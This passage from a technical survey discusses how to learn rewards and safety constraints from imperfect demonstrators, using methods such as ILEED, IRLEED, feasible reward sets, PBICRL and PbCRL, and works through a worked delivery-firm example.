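The expertise depends on two lists of learned numbers, one for the skills the state requires and one for the skills the person has. The better the lists match, the higher the expertise. ILEED adjusts both lists and the expert policy together to maximise the likelihood of all the recorded actions.

ILEED has no explicit weights, but differentiating the log-likelihood shows that each recorded action affects the expert policy in proportion to

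xᵢπ / (xᵢπ + (1 − xᵢ)/n),

which is the probability that the action came from the expert policy and not from random choice. Suppose there are two possible actions and the expert policy takes the recorded one 90% of the time. The action then counts 0.97 if the demonstrator's expertise is 0.95, and 0.31 if it is 0.2.

In one task from the Robomimic collection of robot demonstrations, an arm had to place a square nut on a rod. Two good, two middling and two poor operators supplied the data. Averaged over seven combinations of operators, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts, compared with 61.6% for the best standard copying method. The gain was 7 to 8 percentage points with two operators of similar skill, 3 to 4 points with four operators, and zero with all six. If the gain came from differences in skill, one would expect it to grow as operators of different skill were added, although the larger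 datasets may have left less to improve.

ILEED's skill estimates look sensible. From recorded chess endgames, it ranked five groups of players in the same order as their ratings, though the estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. Letting expertise vary by state helped in only one of four experiments, a simulated sequence of three tasks in which each demonstrator was good at a different one. When the demonstrators acted almost at random outside their speciality, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

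ILEED can represent a poor demonstrator only as a noisy expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add a second kind of fault, which is pursuing slightly the wrong goal. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i follows the reward r + δᵢ, where r is the shared true reward and δᵢ is that person's error. A separate parameter βᵢ describes how consistently the person pursues it, as β did for the trainee driver. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method updates the weights in the shared reward by

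Σ βᵢ (demonstrator i's average features − the model's average features for i).

Consistent people therefore have more influence on the shared reward. The update for each δᵢ uses only the term for person i. βᵢ rises if person i collects more of their own estimated reward than the model predicts.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers one reward from everybody's data, yields a policy that earns exactly the average of what the demonstrators earned. IRLEED can do better, but this is not guaranteed, because the likelihood allows it to set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by their own error. The researchers penalise large errors to discourage this, but they do not prove that the method recovers the true reward.

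Across 121 combinations of demonstrator consistency and reward error in a simulated grid, IRLEED earned on average 30.3% more than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On a lunar-landing game with demonstrators who were both erratic and mistaken about the goal, it reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score without further practice in the game, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED. When the demonstrations were clean, the three methods tested on this game performed almost equally.

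### Selecting robot demonstrations by quality

Recent work in robotics has mostly moved from weighting demonstrations to selecting them. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations for robot training, distinguishes scores based on the demonstration itself from scores based on its usefulness for a target task or policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) takes the second approach, estimating each demonstration's influence on the trained policy. It reports success rates up to 23.2% better in simulation and up to 30.0% better on real robots than those from selection based on state and action features. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scores a demonstration by its causal effect on the policy's expected return.

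Scores of the first kind are cheaper to compute. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by power spectral density, a measure of how much energy a signal has at each frequency, and treats low values as signs of smooth, skilled movement. But when Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, worked through the formula, they found that it adds up the energy over all frequencies. By a standard identity, the sum equals

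(number of recorded positions)² × (average squared distance of the positions from the origin).

Shuffling the positions into a random order would not change the score, so the score cannot measure smoothness. On the square-nut task, it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999.

Length indicates skill to some extent. Among the shortest quarter of the demonstrations, 60 out of 75 came from the better operators and only 3 from the worst. Training on the shortest half gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half. But training on everything gave 79.7%, and no selection that Xu and colleagues tried was significantly better than that. Keeping the shortest three-quarters seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%, but when they evaluated the same training runs differently, it lowered success by one point. Selecting by a diversity score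 kept 51 demonstrations by the worst operators and 2 by the best, and success fell to 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) likewise found that scores computed from actions alone miss the structural defects that make a trained policy worse.

### What happens when the target is a constraint

No published study appears to have used 2IWIL, IC-GAIL, CAIL, ILEED or IRLEED to infer a constraint. In the closest work, *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) instead look for constraints under which the demonstrations come as close as possible to satisfying the conditions for an optimum. They report that this tolerates imperfect demonstrators. To see how skill weights would behave, one has to apply the skill-weighting formulas to an example such as the delivery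 firm.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a learned constraint as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. A weight that rises with reward therefore gives the detours that reveal the rule less influence than the shortcuts that break it.

A fair skill score would compare each driver with the best that anyone could do under the same rule, but the learner is still trying to find that rule. Researchers tend to use reward instead. Zhang and colleagues ranked trajectories by return, the total reward collected. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence labels for 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward. This is harmless if breaking the rule also lowers the reward. In CAIL's robot-arm experiments, moving the obstacle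 reduced the reward by 2,000 points, so the ranking already penalised collisions. In constraint learning, however, the reward usually doesn't include the rule.

Weighting demonstrations by return can favour those that break safety rules. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses recordings of six simulated tasks from a standard safety collection. For each task, it selects 50 high-cost trajectories from a larger pool of successful ones. In all six tasks, the high-cost trajectories had a higher average return than the whole pool. For a two-legged robot with a speed limit, they had an average return of 4,007 and an average cost of 616, compared with 2,810 and 125 for the pool.

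The effect on a budget is easy to calculate. Take again the firm with 70 trajectories that each spend 1 minute above the speed limit and 30 that spend 6. Suppose a skill score based on speed gives the cautious trajectories a weight of 0.2 and the costly ones a weight of 1. The estimated budget is then

(0.2 × 70 × 1 + 1 × 30 × 6) / (0.2 × 70 + 1 × 30) = 194 / 44 = 4.41,

compared with 2.5 without weights. In general,

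weighted budget = unweighted budget + (covariance of weight and cost) / (average weight).

Skill weights tighten the budget only if the skilled drivers also spend less time above the limit. If the weights are unrelated to cost, the budget does not change, however accurately they measure skill, and if they rise with cost, it loosens. If the 30 high-cost trajectories came from trainees who were slow overall but kept misjudging their speed, the weights would be reversed and the estimate would fall to 1.39.

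Under a hard constraint, lowering a demonstration's weight does not reduce its effect unless the weight is exactly zero. A trip past the school has zero likelihood if the ban holds, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Multiplying that by any positive weight still gives minus infinity, so the trip rules out the ban. The learner must therefore decide which trips to delete, and a score based on speed would delete the wrong ones.

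Weights do change a learned permissibility, because the fit matches the weighted frequency of each action. Suppose the firm keeps only the shortest half of its trips, the rule that beat random selection on the square-nut task. The school street is the faster route, so every trip past the school is kept. The share of such trips rises from 26% to 53%, and the penalty that the maximum-entropy formula fits to the street falls from 3.02 to 1.89, which is less than the shortcut is worth.

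ILEED would go wrong differently, because it is not given the reward and estimates each person's skill from how well a single expert policy explains their choices. With 70 lorry drivers and 30 car drivers, the likelihood is highest when the expert policy always takes the ring road. The lorry drivers look like perfect experts, and the car drivers look as if they choose at random, although they are sensibly using a road that is open to them. With 30 lorry drivers and 70 car drivers, the best-fitting expert policy prefers the school street and the lorry drivers look random, so the trips that reveal the weight limit have almost no influence. The switch happens when lorry drivers make up about 32% of the group.

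IRLEED would at least preserve some evidence of the rule. It would model the lorry drivers' detours as an error in their reward, a strong dislike of the school street, and someone inspecting the fitted errors could notice that all the lorry drivers share it. But the method treats that dislike as an error to exclude from the shared reward, and its penalty on large errors leads it to underestimate the dislike.

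### Scoring compliance separately

One fix is to score each demonstration separately for skill and compliance, because they affect different parts of the inference. If a driver obeys the rules, everything the driver does must be allowed, however clumsy it is. When a skilled driver avoids an advantageous action, that action is probably forbidden.

| | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
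| **Skilled** | Shows what is allowed, and detours point to bans | Makes forbidden actions look allowed |
| **Unskilled** | Shows what is allowed, but detours may be mistakes | Makes forbidden actions look allowed, and detours may be mistakes |

Both scores fit into the maximum-entropy likelihood. For a set C of bans, the learner would maximise

Σ wᵢ log P(trajectoryᵢ | C, βᵢ),

where the weight wᵢ now depends only on compliance and βᵢ describes skill. A trainee who obeys the rules would keep a full weight and have a low βᵢ. The trainee's trips could then still rule out a mistaken ban, while each detour would count for little as evidence of a new one. A fast driver who ignores the limit would have a weight of zero. This combination is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested.

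The labels for wᵢ would have to come from someone who can recognise a violation, which is often easier than writing the rule down. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, point out that such labels often exist already, for instance as accident records or as users' reports of toxic chatbot answers. Their method needs a small set of trajectories known to break the rules and a larger unlabelled set. It learns a cost function by comparing random batches from the two sets, on the assumption that the known violations cost more on average. It then imitates each unlabelled trajectory with the weight

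exp(−estimated cost / T),

where a smaller T penalises costly trajectories more severely. With 50 known violations and 200 unlabelled trajectories, the trained policies were safer than those of four rival methods on four of six simulated tasks and competitive on the other two.

Those experiments test a compliance score only among skilled demonstrators, because Burnwal and colleagues kept only trajectories with above 50% of the total reward. In their later work on OSIL, they mixed skill with compliance in the labels by adding low-reward trajectories to the set of known violations on two tasks. Neither OSIL nor any of the methods compared with it then learned a safe policy, because 50 examples could not cover both the many ways to perform badly and the ways to break the rule. OSIL was less affected by a simpler kind of labelling error. It still did better than the other methods when 20% of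 the supposed violations were ordinary trajectories, though its results worsened as that share rose to 50%.

Labels can also record degrees of violation. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) do this by asking people to rank groups of demonstrations. The formulas in 2IWIL would also work with compliance labels, because they don't depend on what the confidence measures. Wu and colleagues suggest using it for other properties, such as whether a generated chemical is soluble.

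Estimating the skill score βᵢ requires separate data. The firm could use journeys on which the fastest route is open to everyone, so that a slow trip cannot result from obeying a rule. To choose these journeys, the firm needs some prior idea of where the rule might apply, but it does not need to know the rule itself.

With a soft constraint, the compliance score should apply to the driver, not to each trip. One driver with a budget of 2.5 minutes could legally have made all 100 trips in the speeding example. Weighting each trip by exp(−cost) would give almost no weight to the 30 trips at 6 minutes and lower the estimated budget to 1.01 minutes, far stricter than the real one. SafeMIL avoids this error only because it trains a policy and does not estimate a budget.

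To label compliance correctly, the labeller must also know which rule applies to whom. Cars may drive past the school, but lorries may not. A labeller who has only the lorry rule in mind would mark all the car trips past the school as violations, and the learner would then treat the street as closed to everyone.

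## Using known limits on each demonstrator's error

Weighting demonstrators by skill requires estimating that skill, and an error in the estimate shifts the result by an unknown amount. An alternative is to set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour and keep every explanation that fits all the limits. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for agents with an unknown reward and no constraint, and it needs changes before it can produce a cost function.

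### The set of compatible rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider K demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For a reward r, the loss of demonstrator k is the difference between what the best policy would earn and what the demonstrator earns:

Lₖ(r) = max over ρ of Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ ρₖ(s, a) r(s, a),

where ρₖ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the maximum covers the occupancy measures of all policies. Someone declares a limit δₖ on each loss. The feasible reward set then contains every r for which Lₖ(r) ≤ δₖ holds for all K demonstrators. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise shrinking every reward would satisfy any limit.

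The maximum in this definition is awkward to compute, but linear programming removes it. A reward belongs to the set exactly when one can find a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action,

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ ρₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ δₖ for every demonstrator,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The inequality for states and actions makes v(s) at least as large as anything an agent could earn from s onwards. The inequality for demonstrators compares that amount with what each of them earned. Both are linear in r and v, so a standard solver can search the set.

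An invented example with a single state shows how the limits work. Every morning, drivers choose between the ring road and a country road, both open to everyone. The ring road has a reward of x and the country road 1 − x. The true x is 0.8, which the learner does not know. Ana takes the ring road on 90% of her trips and Ben on 50% of his, so Ana really loses 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 and Ben loses 0.30. The firm declares slightly looser limits:

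| Driver | Trips on the ring road | Declared limit | Compatible values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Both together | | | 0.45 to 0.85 |

Ana's limit rules out rewards that clearly favour the country road, because she hardly ever takes it. Ben's limit of 0.35 sets the upper end of the range, because he takes the country road half the time and his loss would exceed the limit if the ring road were worth much more. Ben's mistakes are informative when the firm knows how large his loss can be, although a weighting method would largely ignore him.

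### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the greatest loss that demonstrator would have under any reward still in the set. Among the rewards that fit Ana's limit, Ben's loss is greatest at x = 0.95, where it is 0.45, so any limit for Ben below 0.45 removes some rewards.

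The paper also gives a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Let α be the share of the newcomer's time spent on state-action pairs that nobody had visited, and let N be the number of pairs already visited. The set shrinks if the limit on the newcomer's error is below α/N. The proof uses a reward spread equally over the visited pairs, which makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but leaves the newcomer α/N short of optimal.

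A smaller set is useful only if it narrows toward the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy has under any reward in the set. In the example, this policy always takes the ring road, and its largest loss is 0.1, at x = 0.45. They prove two bounds, both of which assume the declared limits are true. In one, the error is at most a demonstrator's distance from the optimal occupancy measure plus that demonstrator's limit, and the same holds for any mixture of demonstrators. For Ana this gives 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29, compared with an actual error of 0.1, so the bound can be loose.

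The other bound does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. A reward counts as wrong if the truly optimal policy would lose more than some tolerance η under it. Demonstrator k's loss under a wrong reward equals the optimal policy's loss plus the optimal policy's lead over k. If that lead is at least δₖ − η, k's loss exceeds its known limit δₖ, which rules out the reward. The theorem guarantees this lead by requiring that k's loss is within η of δₖ under some correct reward, and that the lead is at least as large under the wrong reward as under the correct one. If every wrong reward meets these conditions for some demonstrator, the error is at most η.

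Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage. It can fail even when each part of the task has a demonstrator who does it well. Suppose each morning's drive passes through either a northern or a southern junction, with equal probability and equal stakes. One driver chooses the better road only at the northern junction, and another only at the southern one. A reward that swaps the values of the roads at both junctions gives each driver the same loss as the true reward does, so any limits on the drivers' losses that are consistent with the true reward are also consistent with the swapped one.

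*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner has an optimal demonstrator as well as weaker ones with known limits on their error. Its motivating case is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and beginners. The optimal expert shows which actions are best, and the weaker ones limit how much worse the other actions can be. If the firm had an optimal driver, that driver would take the ring road every day and the range would become 0.5 to 0.85, which excludes the slightly wrong rewards between 0.45 and 0.5 that remain without such a driver.

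Poiani and colleagues find that a weaker demonstrator adds information only by taking actions that the expert avoids. The extra demonstrators also make the set harder to estimate. The number of samples needed can grow as the demonstrators' action probabilities get smaller.

### Choosing one reward from the set

The set always contains a useless reward that is the same for every state and action. Every demonstrator is optimal under it, so it satisfies every limit. In the example, this reward is x = 0.5.

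Kim and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as requiring that actions nobody took be worse by some margin, or using known differences in performance between demonstrators. In their experiments, they instead choose the reward function that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks a road at random, this rule gives x = 0.95 for Ana alone and x = 0.85 for Ana and Ben together, so including Ben's poor record brings the estimate closer to the true value of 0.8.

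A lower limit on the loss would also exclude the constant reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set for an expert whose loss lies in a known range. If the firm knew that Ben's loss was at least 0.25, x would have to be at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. Ana's limit rules out the low values, which leaves x between 0.75 and 0.85. However, a lower limit can split the set into separate pieces, which a single linear program cannot describe.

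Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, learning the feasible set reliably requires at least as many samples of the expert's behaviour as there are states, even when the rewards and dynamics have a simple linear structure. Collecting that many samples is impossible for a real car. The researchers propose scoring each reward by how much the expert would lose under it, instead of classifying it as inside or outside the feasible set.

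### Comparison with likelihood and ranking

Kim and colleagues prove that two common estimators can have a constant error on data for which the paper's own error bound is arbitrarily small. One is a maximum-entropy estimator with a fixed consistency β for each demonstrator. Suppose one driver takes the better road on 99% of trips and has a limit of 0.01, while two others always take the worse road and have a limit of 1. No loss can exceed 1, so a limit of 1 excludes nothing, and the good driver's limit keeps the error to about 0.01. With β = 1 for everyone, the maximum-entropy estimator rates the worse road as better by 0.71 because more trips use it. A lower β for the bad drivers only increases the number of them needed to produce this mistake.

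The proof for ranking methods, which learn a reward from judgements about which demonstration is better, uses three actions. Every comparison is between the worst demonstrator and another demonstrator, who in most cases usually takes the second-best action. The fitted reward therefore assigns all of the reward to the second-best action and none to the best.

These results are correct, but the comparisons somewhat favor the feasible-set method because it uses error limits that the other methods are not given. A limit of 1 means that a demonstrator may be worthless, and an analyst who knew this would remove that person's trips before fitting a likelihood. The ranking example includes an optimal demonstrator with a declared limit of zero, but the ranking method is not given that limit. The maximum-entropy proof also fixes β in advance, so it does not cover IRLEED, which estimates β together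 with the reward.

The experiments give the demonstrators complementary knowledge. In a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner, 20 portals carry an agent from one square to another. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and measured the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
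|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 (the last is optimal) | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The single-portal result is the most striking, because the error falls by almost 90% even though no demonstrator improves. But every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, regardless of what they knew, so the experiment tested a shared setting more than knowledge of each person's error. The experiment also fell outside the simple α/N test. Trips could start on any square, so each policy visits all 400 squares, and on the theory's scale the test would require limits below about 0.0025. The loss measure would also give the constant reward a perfect score of zero, and only the rule for choosing a reward guards against selecting it.

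In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each demonstrator knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name in 63.7% of cases after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance.

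It is unclear how much of this gain came from the limits, because the feasible-set version also received a baseline in which every tool name was "unknown". Subtracting that baseline from the demonstrations cancels the demonstrators' mistakes and leaves the lines they got right.

### From rewards to costs

In constraint learning, the reward is usually known and the cost function is not. The following derivation for several demonstrators is new here. Suppose they share a cost function c and demonstrator k has a declared budget εₖ. Then

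Σ ρₖ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ εₖ,

which is one linear inequality in c per demonstrator. Their intersection is again a convex set, but a cost of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. Something must also show that the demonstrators passed up better-paid behaviour.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows how much known limits on demonstrators' error can help in learning hard constraints. A 5-by-5 grid has about 34 million possible forbidden regions. Four safe demonstrations ruled out all but 256 of them, and treating the shorter paths that the demonstrators had avoided as unsafe left 3.

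For soft constraints, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) derives the set of costs compatible with a single optimal expert. If an action the expert never takes would earn more reward, the expert must have used up the budget, and the action must lead to a higher expected cost than the expert's choice.

A limit on error extends this to imperfect demonstrators. Let δₖ now limit how much less demonstrator k earns than the best policy within k's budget. Write R(π) and C(π) for the expected cumulative reward and cost of a policy π, and Rₖ for what the demonstrator earned. Then

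if R(π) > Rₖ + δₖ, then C(π) > εₖ.

Otherwise π would be within budget and k's loss would exceed the limit. The condition covers infinitely many policies, but linear-programming duality reduces it to a finite list of linear inequalities for each demonstrator, with a small margin replacing the strict inequality.

Take the van's original routes again, with 10 minutes for the school street and 12 for the ring road. Suppose only the school street has a cost, s per trip, and its true value is 1. Cara and Dan have different budgets:

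| Driver | Trips past the school | Budget | Limit on wasted minutes | s from the budget alone | s with avoided routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Dan | 40% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 to 1.25 | 0.91 to 1.25 |
| Both together | | | | 0 to 1 | 0.91 to 1 |

Dan averages 11.2 minutes, so any policy that averages less than 10.9 must exceed his budget. Such a policy uses the school street on more than 55% of trips, which means 0.55 × s is at least 0.5. The budgets alone would have allowed a cost of zero.

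### Limits that are too tight or too loose

If the firm declares a limit of 0.2 for Ben, whose real loss is 0.30, x can be at most 0.7. The set then runs from 0.45 to 0.7 and excludes the true value, but nothing about it looks wrong. An empty set would reveal the mistake, but a feasible reward set is never empty because the constant reward satisfies every limit. Declaring both Ana and Ben perfect leaves only x = 0.5, which would mean the roads are equally good. A limit of 0.45 or more for Ben is too loose to add any information beyond Ana's record.

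If a declared limit is too low, the cost set can become empty, which gives some warning. Suppose the firm declares a limit of 0.15 minutes per trip for Dan, who actually wastes 0.2. Then s must be at least 1.05, but Cara's budget requires it to be at most 1, so no cost fits both. With Dan's record alone, the range would be 1.05 to 1.25, which excludes the true cost with no sign of the error. If the declared limit is 1.2 minutes or more, no route is fast enough to count as avoided, and a cost of zero is possible again.

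Setting the budget too high is riskier than setting the limit on wasted minutes too high, because the budget appears in both inequalities. Declaring a budget of 0.4 for Cara instead of 0.2 shifts her range for s to 1.6 to 2. For Cara alone this only changes the scale, but it makes her record incompatible with Dan's. A firm that is unsure of the budget can use the highest plausible value in the inequality for the driver's own cost and the lowest in the one for avoided routes. With a budget between 0.15 and 0.25, Cara's range widens to 0.6 to 1.25 and still contains the true value.

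In practice, researchers often choose the limits themselves. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) sets its limits according to the user's confidence in the demonstrations, and counts a trajectory as a likely violation only if it outperforms the demonstration by that margin. When the true limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with mild ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But a limit chosen this way may be wrong, and then the recovery theorems don't apply.

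Chou and colleagues warn that little may be learned when the limit is loose. As a compromise, in a test with people steering a simulated car, they treated any path that scored more than 10% better than the human's as certainly unsafe. For paths with a smaller advantage, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero as the advantage shrank. The learned region had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

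A delivery firm can set the limit more easily because it knows the reward. It can measure how many minutes each driver wastes on the journeys it uses to estimate skill, where no rule applies, and use that figure as the limit on other journeys. It should add a margin, since a driver may waste more time on a harder route.

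## Learning costs from demonstrations ranked or sorted by safety

An error limit requires a number for every driver, and a number that is slightly too low can exclude the true cost without warning. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two trips than to set such a number. Several methods therefore learn from demonstrations that someone has ranked or sorted into groups, which can include demonstrations that broke the rule.

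### From ranked rewards to ranked costs

Researchers first used rankings to learn rewards. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to train a network to give the higher-ranked trajectory of each pair the larger total reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the learner ends up about as good as the demonstrators. A ranking also shows the direction of improvement. If a firm ranks trips of 20, 18 and 16 minutes from worst to best, the learner can infer that a 12-minute trip would be better still, although nobody has made one. On simulated robots and video games, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Its successor, D-REX, needs no human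 ranking. According to Burnwal and colleagues, it learns a policy that imitates the demonstrations, then adds noise to that policy to produce trajectories of varying quality. Extrapolation can still go wrong. Kim and colleagues proved that a ranking method can settle on the second-best action.

To learn a cost in this way, the learner keeps the known reward fixed and looks for a penalty that explains the order. Suppose someone ranks a 12-minute trip on the ring road above a 10-minute trip past the school. If only minutes mattered, the order would be the other way round. With a penalty of p minutes on the school street, the Bradley–Terry model gives this ranking a probability of

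exp(p − 2) / (exp(p − 2) + 1).

This probability is 0.12 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 2 and 0.95 with a penalty of 5. It keeps rising with the penalty p, so the learner could conclude only that the penalty exceeds about 2, even from a thousand identical rankings. To find an upper limit, the learner needs a rater who prefers the school trip to some slower trip that obeys the rule, and no such rater exists if the ban is absolute.

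### Ranked groups with margins

Papadimitriou and Brown developed this idea into a method called PBICRL (preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning). It describes each state by features φⱼ, such as whether the agent is inside a certain region. The reward in a state is

r(s) = Σ (wⱼ + zⱼ pⱼ) φⱼ(s),

where wⱼ is the known weight of feature j, pⱼ is an unknown penalty and zⱼ is a switch equal to 0 or 1. The switch records whether the feature is a constraint at all. Without it, small errors in the fitted penalties would make every feature look like a weak constraint.

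A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, for example good, bad and very bad. Every demonstration in a better group then counts as preferred to every demonstration in a worse one, so sorting 180 demonstrations into three equal groups produces 10,800 comparisons. If trajectory i is in the better group, the model gives the comparison with trajectory j a probability of

exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βR̄ⱼ)).

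R̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step. Averaging makes trajectories of different lengths comparable, but it also dilutes a single violation in a long trajectory. As before, β measures consistency. The margin m depends on the two groups being compared, and when m is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a larger m, the ranking is likely only if the difference in R̄ is larger, so fitting the model pushes the groups further apart. Margins add information that a plain ranking lacks, such as how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brush a tree branch.

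PBICRL fits the penalties and switches by random sampling. It starts from random values, and each round picks one feature and flips its switch or adds a little random noise to its penalty. It then recomputes the likelihood of all the comparisons and keeps the change if the likelihood has risen. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, so it can escape from a poor region. It returns the most probable combination it found. Each round only adds up rewards over the recorded trajectories, whereas the methods described earlier alternate between fitting a constraint and training a policy.

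Papadimitriou and Brown first tested PBICRL on a simulated point that had to reach a corner of a plane. The true penalty was −10 for entering an orange region and −100 for entering a red one. They gave the method the rewards for approaching the goal and for finishing quickly, along with 60 demonstrations in each of three groups. With all margins at zero, it switched on only the two real constraints, while a version without switches also penalized distance to the goal and elapsed time. Nonzero margins were still needed to learn how much worse the red region was. The researchers assumed an expert who knew that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. They tried several sets of margins and kept the one that best reproduced this ratio, which brought the learned penalties closer to the true values. They used the same procedure in a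 test with a simulated robot arm and penalties of −20 and −100. In both tests the assumed ratio matched the true rewards, but a real person would have to judge it by eye.

In another experiment, two simulated running robots lost reward for going past an invisible line, and the method had to find the line as well as the penalty. It received 100 safe and 100 violating trajectories:

| Robot | True position of the line | Squared error, PBICRL | Squared error, baseline | Running time, PBICRL | Running time, baseline |
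|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 8 | 0.073 | 69.74 | 55 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Ant (four legs) | 10 | 0.20 | 103.37 | 53 minutes | 6.3 hours |

The baseline was the method of Gaurav and colleagues, which learns soft constraints from an expert's demonstrations. It received 200 trajectories presented as good, although some crossed the line, and none labelled bad. The square roots of its errors are 8.4 and 10.2, about the distance from the starting point to the line. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it tended to put the constraint near the start. Because the baseline failed, the comparison shows how useful labelled violations are but gives little evidence of how PBICRL would compare with another method that also had them.

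PBICRL can also fail when it has few demonstrations. With 20 per group on HalfCheetah, the average error over five runs was 50.68 with a standard deviation of 98.68, which is almost exactly what one failed run and four good ones would produce. The average error fell to 0.13 with 50 per group and to 0.017 with 200. In all these tests the constraint was a line whose general form the method was given in advance, so the results do not show how well it would find an irregular region.

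### A correct order with the wrong average

A cost function can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost, which is what a budget limits, badly wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, attribute this to cascading accidents. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Suppose nine trips each have a cost of 1, a tenth has a cost of 41, and the budget is an average of 4 per trip. The true average is 5, over budget. A fitted cost function that gives the tenth trip 6 instead of 41 keeps the order and still puts that trip above 4. But the average falls to 1.5, so the policy that produced these trips looks safe.

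The method of Li and colleagues, called PbCRL, uses two kinds of label. One records which trajectory in a pair is safer, and the other records whether each trajectory stays within the limit. The fitted cost Ĉ has its limit at zero, and the ordinary model gives a trajectory a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−Ĉ)) of being unsafe. Training pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories up, but the push fades as soon as they pass zero. At Ĉ = 1, it has fallen to 0.27 from a maximum of 1. The researchers add what they call a dead zone of width δ, which changes the probability to

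1 / (1 + exp(δ − Ĉ)).

With δ = 1, the push at Ĉ = 1 is 0.50. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, an unsafe trajectory has a higher fitted cost after every training step than it would without the dead zone. They do not prove that the cost reaches the right level; whether it does depends on δ.

PbCRL also rewards variation in the fitted costs, because a policy can learn little from a cost function that is nearly flat. On a navigation task called Goal, this term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 at almost the same cost. The researchers tested the whole method on six simulated robot tasks. The results for the three navigation tasks were as follows, with the return in brackets:

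| Task | Cost limit | Policy trained on the true cost | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

PbCRL kept the average cost within the limit on all six tasks, while the ordinary fit exceeded it on five. On Button, the ordinary fit was slightly more accurate, at 82% compared with 80%, but its policy exceeded the limit by almost 11. So high accuracy on labelled trajectories does not guarantee that a learned constraint is strict enough.

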